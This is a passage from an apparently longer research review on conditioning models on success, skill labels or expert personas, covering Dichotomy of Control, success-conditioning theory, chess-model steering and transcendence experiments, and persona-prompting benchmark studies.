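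Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, replace the return with a learned summary of the run, *z*. Their example is a choice between a certain return of 10 and a 1% chance of 100. Conditioning on 100, the highest return in the data, makes the model choose the long shot every time and average 1. They therefore train *z* to help predict the player's actions under two constraints:

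I(reward; *z* | history, action) = 0 and I(next state; *z* | history, action) = 0

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The summary *z* can record that a player chose the long shot, but not that it paid off. A second network learns the average return for each *z*. When the model is used, the method samples many values of *z* and picks the one with the highest predicted return. The long shot returns only 1 on average, so the method prefers the certain 10. Yang and colleagues prove that, with perfect training, the model earns the average return that the second network predicts.

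"Dichotomy of Control" tested conditioning on success with a two-armed slot machine. The better arm pays out 90% of the time and the worse arm 10%, but the recorded players pulled the better arm only 10% of the time. The better arm is nine times as likely to win but was pulled one-ninth as often, so the recorded wins are split evenly between the arms. A model conditioned on winning therefore pulls each arm half the time and wins 50% of its pulls. With 1,000 recorded pulls, the paper's own method, also called Dichotomy of Control, came close to the best possible 90%. In a game of crossing slippery ice, the methods did about equally well when 30% of the recorded actions were random. At 70%, Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably.

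The summary *z* describes how a player acts and omits the outcome, so it is closer than a return is to a description of an author. But a network can separate conduct from luck only if the data includes similar situations with different outcomes, and documents about an unsolved problem contain few such cases.

### What conditioning on success guarantees

On the slot machine, conditioning on a win nearly tripled the recorded players' 18% success rate, though the result was still far below the possible 90%. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that a model conditioned on success does at least as well as the recorded players, even when outcomes depend heavily on chance. The proof requires that success be a yes-or-no outcome and that the model reproduce exactly the choices the players made when they succeeded.

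For a single decision the proof is short. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the recorded players take action *a*, and *q*(*a*) the probability that it succeeds. The model takes each action in proportion to *p*(*a*) × *q*(*a*), so its success rate is

Σₐ *p*(*a*) × *q*(*a*)² / Σₐ *p*(*a*) × *q*(*a*)

This is the average of *q*² divided by the average of *q*. Because an average of squares is never less than the square of the average, the result can't be lower than the old success rate, the average of *q*. As a fraction of the old rate, the gain is

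(standard deviation of *q* / average of *q*)²

Russo calls this quantity action-influence because it measures how much the players' choices affected their success. It also equals the χ² divergence, a measure of difference, between the model's choices and theirs, so the model differs from the players only as much as their choices affected success. In longer runs, the relative gain from any state is at least the action-influence at that state.

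The guaranteed gain can be tiny. Suppose one arm of a slot machine pays out with probability 0.495 and the other with 0.505, and the recorded players pulled each equally often. A model conditioned on success pulls the better arm 50.5% of the time, and its success rate is

0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005

The old win rate was 0.5, and always pulling the better arm would give 0.505, so conditioning closes 1% of the gap. With enough data, anyone could tell almost for certain which arm is better. But conditioning on success estimates which arm a player pulled given that they won, and a win is only weak evidence of that.

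The theorem is consistent with the gambling example. If success means a return of exactly 1, conditioning raises the success rate from 1/2 to 5/6, but the average return is still negative because the losses are so large. Russo compares the model with the players it learned from, whereas Paster and colleagues compare it with the requested return and the best available action.

### Setting the bar too high

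Many tasks have graded returns, so users often define success as a return above some threshold. The theorem then guarantees that more runs will pass the threshold, but not that the average return will rise. In the choice between a certain 10 and a 1% chance of 100, suppose the recorded players took each option half the time. If success means a return above 50, a model conditioned on success will always take the gamble, which raises the success rate from 0.5% to 1% but lowers the expected return from 5.5 to 1.

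| What the model conditions on | Takes the certain 10 | Chance of 100 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.5% | 5.5 |
| Success, drawn in proportion to the return | 90.9% | 0.09% | 9.2 |
| A return of at least 10 | 99.0% | 0.01% | 9.9 |
| A return of 100 | 0% | 1% | 1.0 |

The theorem still holds in the bottom row, since the chance of reaching 100 has doubled, but the average return has fallen sharply. The second row uses a definition of success that Russo recommends for theoretical purposes. It rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and counts each run as a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. The success rate then equals the average rescaled return, so conditioning on success can't lower the average.

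A moderate threshold does even better here because it separates the two options more sharply. Russo finds the same pattern with 100 options, one of which reliably returns about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often land near 0 or 1. At a threshold of 0.8, the reliable option passes 92% of the time and a typical volatile one 30%. At 0.99 the figures are 1.5% and 6.4%, so conditioning on passing favours the volatile options. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, likewise warns that conditioning on high returns can favour actions that occasionally return a lot over those with a high average.

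### What carries over to text

Writing text involves less chance than most games, because whatever token the model chooses becomes part of the text. If success depends only on the finished text, exact conditioning works every time. For example, a proof's validity depends only on what it says, so an ideal predictor conditioned on "this text contains a valid proof" would write one, as long as its training gave such a text some probability.

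Conditioning on the label "valid proof" is weaker than conditioning on actual validity, since invalid proofs can carry the label too. A real network also has to estimate, at each token, how likely the text is to end up as a valid proof. For text, Russo shows that an imperfect model's success rate differs from the ideal one by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the model's excess prediction loss. This bound guarantees a difference of at most ten percentage points only if the excess loss over the whole text, however long, is at most 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits).

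Paster and colleagues nevertheless count conversation among the tasks that involve chance, because part of the situation is hidden. The truth of a statement often depends on facts that the model lacks, and then Russo's guarantee can fail. Suppose (with invented numbers) that customers ask a shop about delivery dates. For 10% of the questions, the staff have looked up the date, though the transcript doesn't show the lookup. They give the date, and the customer is satisfied. For the rest, they offer to find out, which satisfies half the customers. A model trained on the transcripts can't look anything up, and any date it gives is wrong.

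| Who answers | States a date | Satisfied customers |
|---|---|---|
| The staff | 10% | 55% |
| A model that imitates the staff | 10% | 45% |
| A model conditioned on the staff's successes | 18% | 41% |
| A model conditioned on its own successes | 0% | 50% |

The staff state a date only after looking it up, so stating a date is correlated with success. Conditioning on their successes makes the model state more dates, all of them wrong, and the model satisfies fewer customers than it would by simply imitating the staff. The theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that the recorded choices depended only on what the record shows, and the record leaves out the lookups. Asking a model for a confident expert answer carries the same risk whenever experts are confident because of something they don't write down.

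The bottom row describes a model that answers customers itself and then learns from the answers that satisfied them. Nothing hidden influenced its choices, so the guarantee applies again and the invented dates disappear. Russo notes that developers commonly post-train language models this way, on the models' own successful outputs. But if customers don't notice wrong dates before they rate an answer, the model learns to produce answers that merely sound right.

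### Asking for more than anyone achieved

Asking a model for superhuman work means conditioning on a return higher than any in the training data. The conditional distribution is then undefined, because Bayes' rule would divide by the probability of that return, which is zero. As Rawat points out, training doesn't constrain what the network does in this case.

Such requests are nevertheless routine. Schmidhuber suggests asking for twice the highest reward so far. Kumar and colleagues trained their models only on returns that had occurred, but hoped they would generalise to larger ones. Chen and colleagues found that requests above the best recorded return sometimes worked on the Atari game Seaquest. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users of Decision Transformer generally set the first target above the theoretical maximum. No player could earn such a return, so the target works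 more like a control set to its highest level than a description of a run.

Conditioning on a higher return than any in the data can help if the task is regular. For example, if longer strides bring more reward at every recorded speed, a network may extend the trend to strides longer than any recorded. In a task that involves chance, it could just as well extend a trend towards larger gambles. Brandfonbrener and colleagues agree that runs with low returns can teach a model something about runs with high returns, but conclude that the best recorded runs fundamentally limit the method.

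Collecting new runs is a safer way to get past that limit, and both of the original methods from 2019 include it. The model acts, its runs are added to the data, and training continues. If each round conditions exactly on success in the latest runs, the success rate never falls, but progress can be slow. With the arms that succeed at rates of 0.495 and 0.505, each round multiplies the odds of pulling the better arm by about 1.02, so raising the probability of pulling it from 50% to 99% takes 230 rounds. An untried action keeps a probability of zero in every round unless the model sometimes acts at random.

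## Chess experiments: inferred skill, labelled skill and altered skill

A high return can be luck, but a chess rating sums up how someone plays over many games, so it is closer to what a user means by a capable author. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above the opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 1/2. A lead of 100 points means a score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. Chess engines such as Stockfish, which at full strength no human can beat, can also grade single moves. The website Lichess publishes its users' games together with their ratings, so researchers know how good the authors of a chess model's training data were.

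A model that receives only the moves has to infer the players' strength from them, much as a language model infers an author from prose. Researchers can instead supply the players' ratings as labels, or keep the same moves and change the model's internal estimate of skill.

### A model that estimates ratings

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million Lichess games with an average rating of 1,690. The models learned to predict the next character of the move list (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 ...) and received neither the rules nor the ratings. The larger model, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. All 100 games in a sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't reproducing memorised games.

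Strong and weak players choose different moves, so estimating skill should help a model predict them. To test whether the model's internal state contains such an estimate, Karvonen trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes that state as input, to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. On positions between turns 25 and 35, the probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Estimating the exact rating worked less well, with an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 for the untrained network. Even a poor guess is rarely far off, because most players in the data had ratings between 1550 and 1900.

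A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information to choose moves. To test whether it does, Karvonen averaged the model's internal state over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, then subtracted the weak average from the strong one to get a skill vector. Adding this vector to the model's state during play (a form of activation steering) should improve its moves if its estimate of skill influences them.

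The opponent was Stockfish at level 0, its weakest setting, which plays at a rating of about 1300. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. Each figure is the model's score over 5,000 games.

| Model and start | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
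| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

By the Elo formula, the random moves lowered the larger model's playing strength by about 420 points, and adding the vector restored about 230 of them. From the normal start, the vector added only 23 points. Karvonen tried several layers and strengths and reported the best results, which exaggerates the small gain from the normal start more than the large one. The vector's effect depends on its sign, so it does more than disturb the network. With the vector subtracted, the larger model plays worse from the normal start than it does after the random moves.

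### Weak players or strange positions

Karvonen attributes the collapse to the model predicting the rest of the game as if weak players were playing it. An ideal predictor would do this too. If a random move is 20% more likely to come from a weak player than from a strong one (an invented figure), 20 such moves multiply the odds that the players are weak by about 38. The model's own weak moves then count as further evidence of weakness. Consistent with this explanation, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skilled. However, the probe was trained on ordinary games and could output only "low" or "high", so it may output "low" for any unusual game.

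Alternatively, the model may play such positions badly regardless of who it infers the players to be, because it has hardly ever processed them.

A third possible explanation, that random moves often leave one side winning, fits the results poorly. Such positions should pull scores towards 50%, but the larger model's score fell far below that. Commenting online as karvonenadam, Karvonen reported a control experiment in which Stockfish level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 both from the normal start and after 20 random moves, and 77.9% after 40. Stockfish evaluates a position without regard to who played the opening, and level 2 kept most of its advantage.

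Balogh and Jelasity (2026) provide evidence for unfamiliarity in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained a somewhat larger model on the same 16 million games, had it play Black, and measured how often it eventually made an illegal move. White always played legally but chose its moves in different ways. An "ordinary" opening consists of ten moves taken from a training game.

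| How White chose its moves | Ordinary opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To make an illegal reply as likely as possible | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| At random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| As the model itself would play | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |

Lichess doesn't allow illegal moves, so even the weakest players in the training data made none. An illegal move is therefore the model's own error, not an imitation of a beginner. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model never learned the abstract rules and makes legal moves mainly by staying close to familiar games. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) found an even larger difference between chess models. One trained on positions from engine games made legal moves in only 28.3% of checkmate puzzles, while one trained mostly on puzzle positions did so in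 99.5%. But the second model was also trained on about 245 times as many positions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity.

The bottom row of the table best resembles an ordinary game, because White isn't trying to cause trouble. In that row, twenty random moves did not make illegal moves more common. The blog post *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023) found something similar with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 for completing text. After ten random moves, 71 of its 73 games against Stockfish contained no illegal move. So a model can still follow the rules after the kind of opening that cut the score of Karvonen's model by three quarters. This favours the explanation by inferred weakness, but only moderately, since a model could get worse at choosing good moves well before it starts making illegal ones.

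The two explanations are also hard to distinguish. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that models trained on human games look reliable because good play concentrates probability on a few moves. A model predicting weak play spreads probability over more moves, some of which may be illegal.

The skill vector is the best evidence that inference matters, because it raised Elo about ten times as much after random moves as from the normal start. Even with the vector added in both cases, though, the larger model still played about 215 points worse after the random opening. Unfamiliarity may account for the rest, or the vector may be an imperfect way of changing the estimate. A cleaner test would use equally unusual positions that strong players had reached on purpose. *Game Arena* (2026) started games between recent general models from 20 popular openings of one move per side, and the models' ranking hardly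 changed, but this doesn't settle the question because those positions are familiar to every model.

### Maia-2 and a true rating label

Maia-2 is a network that predicts human moves from the position and both players' ratings, so it doesn't have to infer skill. The ratings are grouped into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Throughout training they were the real players' ratings, so the label is as reliable as a metadata tag can be. When given a low rating, Maia-2 predicts the mistakes of a low-rated player.

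Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested whether Maia-2 still represents what a stronger player would notice when it is given a low rating. They compiled 172 facts about a position that a program can check, such as whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once or whether a piece has more attackers than defenders. Probes recovered these facts from Maia-2's internal state with about 96% accuracy at every rating. A probe trained on the highest rating still reached about 93% accuracy at the lowest rating. A low rating therefore leaves the information almost intact. The network's design makes this less surprising, because its first stage processes the board before the rating is introduced.

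Jiao and colleagues then tried to get strong moves out of the network while it still had the low rating. To steer it, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the chess network's internal state down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then amplified the features that best indicated a relevant fact, such as a threat to a particular piece. In a separate method, they retrained only the output layer, which turns the internal state into moves and holds 8.2% of the parameters. The table shows the share of positions in which the network chose the best move.

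| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The results with random features show that not every disturbance of the network helps. At the ratings where Maia-2 got these positions wrong, steering with the relevant features also cut the share of blunders from 52.5% to 32.1%. Probe accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so the steering seems to have changed how the network used the information rather than how much information it contained.

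These percentages come from a selected set of positions, so they do not measure general playing strength. Jiao and colleagues started from millions of positions and kept about 1.15 million in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating, finds the best move at a higher one and never reverts as the rating rises further. Maia-2 could therefore already find the best move in all of these positions when given a high enough rating.

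The retrained layer also had a good deal of help, because it was trained on the best moves themselves and there was a separate layer for each of 71 facts. Each layer was tested on positions where its fact was present and the best move dealt with it, so choosing the layer amounted to a hint about what to look for. On positions where the best move dealt with other facts, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original in every band but the lowest. Steering provided a similar hint, since Jiao and colleagues chose the features to suit the position.

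Jiao and colleagues addressed the worry that the layer had merely memorised how to correct low-rated states. A layer trained only on internal states from the highest rating still chose the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band. This is strong evidence that the low-rated state contains nearly everything needed for the better move. It is weaker evidence about how the rating normally has its effect, because the original output layer is the same for all ratings. They did not test language models, and the facts they examined concern only the current board, so plans several moves deep might behave differently.

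### Rating headers in a general model

A written rating can work as well as a numerical input if training makes it reliable. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) attached a text encoder to a strong chess network and trained the combination on human games. A program wrote the prompts by filling in sentences with each game's real ratings, openings and time limits. The system's predicted moves change smoothly as the rating in the prompt goes up. They mostly measured how well the system matches human moves, so their results show control over style more than strength.

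General language models learn about ratings in a less orderly way, from game files that happen to have a header with the players' names, ratings and result. In 2023 a rumour went round that a header naming Magnus Carlsen, then the world's highest-rated player, made GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct play well. *Debunking the Chessboard* put this to the test:

| Header | White's rating in the header | Rating of the model's play |
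|---|---|---|
| World championship, Carlsen against Nepomniachtchi | 2885 | 1742 |
| Tournament in Rennes, with garbled players' names | 2737 | 1752 |

The model played 1,143 points below the rating in the first header and 985 below the rating in the second. The difference between the headers is negligible, though only 99 games used the second, too few to detect a difference of 50 points. More importantly, both headers describe elite players, and without a header for an 1100-rated player, the test can't show whether the model responds to ratings at all.

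The training data may explain why a high rating would add little. According to an OpenAI paper quoted by Willison (2024), the chess games in GPT-4's training data included only players rated 1800 or higher. If GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on a similar collection, which nobody outside OpenAI can confirm, it would predict strong play even without a high rating.

Both headers also gave the result as "1-0", a win for White. Like a requested return, this conditions the model on an outcome, which is a loss whenever the model plays Black. The model often ended a game early by writing "1-0" instead of a move, almost always as Black and usually in a losing position. The header may have encouraged this behaviour, which the blog post treats as something between an accident and a resignation.

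GPT-4, a chat model, received the description in words instead. Its instructions called it "a professional, top international grand-master chess player", but it played at 1371 in the games without illegal moves, far below grandmaster level. The blog post gives no result without that sentence, so it isn't clear whether the description helped.

True statements about the position do not reliably help either. An earlier study of ChessGPT, a language model trained on chess text, reported that stating the evaluation of the position in the prompt raised the model's accuracy from 26.5% to 71.4%. Tang tried a similar approach on 300 checkmate puzzles, stating the number of moves to mate, but accuracy rose only from 27.9% to 30.5%, which could be chance. Tang suggests that such models may be sensitive to the difficulty of the puzzles or the wording of the prompt.

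All of these are old or small models. Sampling temperature did affect the play of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Its rating fell from 1742 at temperature 0 to 1519 at temperature 0.8, with no change in the described author.

### Stronger than every player in the data

Sampling at temperature τ replaces the model's probabilities with

P_τ(move) ∝ P(move)^(1/τ)

At temperature τ = 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicts for that move. Near τ = 0, it almost always plays the most likely move. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) showed that a low temperature can make a model stronger than any player it learned from.

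"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" trained three models with 50 million parameters on Lichess games from 2023, capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models received the moves and result of each game but no ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, while the model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

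Suppose that several players contributed equally to the data in every position. An ideal predictor then gives their choices equal weight, so at temperature 1 its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't be better than the best player's. Lowering the temperature makes the predictor favour the most popular move, which can make it better than every player. Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens at low enough temperatures if and only if always playing the most popular move beats the best player. This condition holds, for example, when the data come from a single player who usually chooses correctly but sometimes moves at random, or from a group in which each member plays perfectly in some positions and randomly in the rest.

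The mistakes therefore have to differ. An invented example has players who find the best move 40% of the time in two positions:

| Position | Best move | Mistakes | Correct at temperature 1 | Correct near temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered mistakes | 40% | Six moves, 10% each | 40% | 100% |
| Shared mistake | 40% | One tempting move, 60% | 40% | 0% |

In the games of the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning rose by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position. Much of the gain came from a few positions where the estimate rose by over 5 points, which fits the idea that weak players lose through occasional blunders and that different players blunder differently. Zhang and colleagues also found that low temperatures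 improved general language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions.

They attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. A player rated 1000 may play roughly like a 1500 player with added mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player with added mistakes. In common positions, the moves in the data capped at 1500 were less varied than in the other two sets. Another possible explanation is that such a small network can't play much better than 1500. In the blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen puts the best of the models trained on the 16 million Lichess games at about 1500 too. That model probably had the same number of parameters, and its training games were considerably better. The rating scales differ slightly, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

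Choosing the most common move in each position need not reproduce any one person's play, so a model that correctly infers players rated 1000 can still play at 1500. Inferring a weak author may therefore lower the quality of the output less than the author's rating suggests, provided that the user samples at a low temperature.

### Recovering ability and going beyond it

The skill vector experiment and the Maia-2 study both support the claim that a model can play below its ability because of the skill level it infers or is given. In each case, changing the model's internal state recovered much of the lost performance. The vector comes closer to do(skill) than a prompt can, because it overrides part of what the model concludes from the random moves while leaving those moves in the context. However, Karvonen needed labelled games to find the vector, and a user who wants a model to act as a better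 alignment researcher has no comparable set of rated researchers.

Adding the vector could not give the network ability it lacked. A player rated 2050 should score well over 90% against an opponent rated 1300, even allowing for differences between the rating scales, but the larger model scored 72.3% from the normal starting position with a vector pointing towards such players. Karvonen suggests that the model was already imitating players better than itself, so there was little left to gain.

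Better training data had a larger effect. Posting as karvonenadam, Karvonen reported that a model trained on Stockfish's games played 100 to 200 points higher than the one trained on human games. The comparison somewhat favours the Stockfish-trained model, because the tests were also against Stockfish.

These experiments don't show whether a model can be made to produce superhuman work. Maia-2's highest skill category is a rating of 2000 and above, and Carlsen's rating is one that a human has achieved. A header with a rating of 3500 would describe an engine, so a model that responded to it would probably predict the moves of an engine in its training data. The models of Zhang and colleagues exceeded the skill of the players in their training data, but only reached a level that millions of people have reached. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is no evidence of "novel solutions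 that a human expert would be incapable of devising".

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this removal of errors skill denoising and distinguish it from two other ways a model can outperform its sources. In skill selection, the model draws on whichever source is good at the question. In skill generalization, it combines what different sources know to answer a question none of them could. They studied these with simulated experts and a made-up collection of facts, and found that diverse data helps. Research on an unsolved problem would presumably need skill generalization.

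Voting could even make an unsolved problem harder to solve. It works in chess because weak players find the best move fairly often, so that move only needs to be more popular than any single mistake. But solving an unsolved problem may depend on an idea that hardly anybody has. If one writer in 10,000 has a solution and the rest would continue the text in some more ordinary way, a low temperature removes the solution along with the errors.

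## Prompting studies: naming an expert author

In chess, a header naming the world champion did not measurably change how GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played. Researchers have run many similar tests with ordinary questions, usually with a persona prompt such as "You are an expert economist". The cleanest tests compare the model's answers with and without the expert label, changing nothing else. If the model treats the label as evidence of ability, and can answer more accurately than it does by default, its accuracy should rise.

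### Multiple-choice questions

The largest early test found no such rise. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles, from "mother" to "software engineer", on open post-trained models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 2,410 questions in 26 subjects from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. No role did significantly better than a control prompt containing only the question, and some lowered accuracy. Matching the role to the subject, so that a lawyer answered the law questions, raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over a mismatched role. Telling the model whom it was talking to also worked slightly better than telling it who it was, which is odd if the label works as evidence about the author.

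Zheng and colleagues found that at least one role often led to the right answer, so picking the best role for each question would raise accuracy significantly. This is weak evidence of hidden expertise, because 162 independent tries with a 5% chance of success each would produce at least one success more than 99.9% of the time. The researchers' attempts to predict the best role in advance did little better than choosing at random.

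Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) appear to contradict this in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*. They gave MMLU questions to Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, and asked which answer it would choose "if you were" a certain person. The model did better as an expert in the exact subject than as an expert in a neighbouring subject, and better as a neighbouring expert than as an expert in an unrelated field. But every prompt included a persona, since even the neutral ones named a person, an average person, a student or an average student. The experiment therefore shows that some personas can work better than others, but it doesn't test whether naming an expert works better than naming nobody.

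Labels that imply less ability can have a much larger effect. Salewski and colleagues had ChatGPT describe 196 types of car as if it were a person of a given age, and had an image classifier use the descriptions to identify the cars in photographs. The classifier got about 4% right when ChatGPT wrote as a 2-year-old and 54.9% when it wrote as a 20-year-old. In a game with two slot machines, Vicuna's winnings rose with the stated age up to 20, then stayed level up to 60.

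More recently, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested 12 personas on six models in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. The tests were groundwork for PRISM, their method of using a persona only where it helps. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest. They suggest that a persona makes the model focus more on following instructions and less on recalling facts.

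The two MMLU results conflict less than they seem to. Zheng and colleagues described each role in one short sentence, and Hu and colleagues found that longer personas did more damage. The type of model also matters. Hu and colleagues saw the largest losses in models trained most heavily to obey system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and they counted Llama among these models. In Zheng and colleagues' study, many roles also lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 70B, while two Qwen models were insensitive to all 162 roles.

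Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, in which a language model grades written answers out of ten. With long expert personas, scores rose by 0.65 for extracting information and by 0.60 for science and engineering, but fell by 0.65 for coding. A single answer can shift these figures substantially, because MT-Bench has only ten questions per category. In one case, Mistral 7B correctly gave the probability that two dice total at least 3 as 35/36. Under a mathematician's persona, it counted nine outcomes below 3 instead of one, and its score fell from 9 to 1.5, enough to lower the model's category average by 0.75.

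The clearest benefit came from the "Safety Monitor" persona, which describes a job more than a kind of knowledge. It raised the share of harmful requests the model refused in JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to get around a model's safety training, from 53.2% to 70.9%.

### Studies that find gains

Some researchers report large gains, mostly in mathematics and reasoning. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) found that its role prompts beat the plain question on most of 12 benchmarks. It suggests that the role leads the model to reason step by step, which chat models of the time often didn't do unless asked. If so, the role could help without telling the model anything about the text's author. But the role prompts also beat a plain request to think step by step on most of the benchmarks, so this explanation may be incomplete.

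The largest reported gain, 44 percentage points, comes from *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models on seven benchmarks with prompts that named an expert and asked the expert to think step by step. Gemma 3 12B went from 23.2% to 67.3% on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five options each. The baseline was close to the 20% expected from random guessing, although the same model solved over 85% of the school arithmetic problems in another benchmark without any role. The low baseline probably reflects how the model formatted its answers, because the scoring program looked for the first token in the right format. A poet persona took Gemma 2 9B down to 3.9% on the same algebra problems, far below guessing, which suggests the same weakness in the scoring. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary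 science questions, Gemma 3 12B fell from 85.4% to 51.4% with its best role.

Khan and colleagues reported only the best role and wording for each model and benchmark, without significance tests. Choosing the best of several prompts produces an apparent gain even if all are equally good. Suppose that rewording a prompt changes whether the answer is right on 14% of questions, with as many answers becoming right as becoming wrong. On the 254 questions of AQuA-RAT, the best of six equally good prompts would then beat a typical one by about two percentage points. With the 24 combinations of role and position that Khan and colleagues tried on GPT-4o mini, the gain would be about three points.

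GPT-4o mini's gain on AQuA-RAT, from 69.3% to 78.7%, is too large for that explanation. Expertise in algebra can hardly be the reason either, because the model scored 79.5% when prompted as a politician. The more likely reason seems to be that the prompt asked it to think "before answering", which the baseline prompt did not.

The most informative part of the study varies a single word. Across six models and three benchmarks, replacing "expert" with "amateur" lowered accuracy in all 18 comparisons, by 4.5% on average. Deleting "expert" or replacing it with "top" also lowered accuracy, by 2.6% on average, presumably because Khan and colleagues had picked the prompts that worked best with the original wording. The meaning of "amateur" therefore accounts for only roughly 2%. This small effect looks real, since "amateur" did worse than "top" in all 18 comparisons.

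*Principled Personas* (2025) falls between these results. Expert personas often helped or made no difference, and occasionally lowered performance. Irrelevant details such as names or colours frequently reduced it, even in the largest models. An ideal predictor might well change its answer if a detail correlated with ability in its training data, but it is hard to see why a colour would.

### Advice, explanations and professional documents

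Exam accuracy may be the wrong measure, since people often name an expert when they want advice or a usable document. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. They compared prompts with no role, a generic expert role, and detailed roles selected by two automatic methods. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced them.

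The overall averages were almost equal, at 4.390 with no role and between 4.349 and 4.382 with one, but with the better of the two selection methods, expert depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy was 4.05 with either no role or a generic expert, and about 4.00 with the detailed roles. The detailed roles raised the average slightly for the 850 requests for advice, from 4.376 to 4.403, and lowered it more for the 284 requests for an explanation, from 4.435 to 4.319. Answers with detailed roles were also substantially longer, and automated judges tend to favour length, so length may explain some of the increase in the depth score.

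Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, used newer models and controlled for length. They took requests in which real users had assigned a role and wrote a second version of each without the role. Both versions included the same checkable constraints, such as using no commas or writing exactly eight sentences. Eight models each answered about 1,340 pairs in conversations of up to five turns. A language model graded expert depth from 1 to 5, and a program checked the constraints.

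| Model | Depth without persona | Depth with persona | Constraints met without persona | Constraints met with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 | 4.20 | 84.5% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 | 3.83 | 78.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 | 3.80 | 89.4% | 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 | 3.25 | 74.9% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.99 | 2.04 | 89.0% | 58.9% |

The gains in depth remained after adjustment for length, and three human graders largely agreed with the model's grades for depth. The changes for Claude and Llama are within the range expected by chance. In one example, a user asked for code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Adding "as a data scientist" led the model to deal with the rarity of sepsis in the data and to warn that the usual fluids can endanger a patient with a brain injury. A multiple-choice test would miss this improvement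 in content.

It is unclear whether the answers also became more correct, because measured correctness rose or fell depending on which language model did the grading. Compliance with the constraints fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models, which a grader's preferences cannot explain. Something in the added text other than the role might explain the drop, because Ji and colleagues did not test a control prompt with an irrelevant phrase in place of the role.

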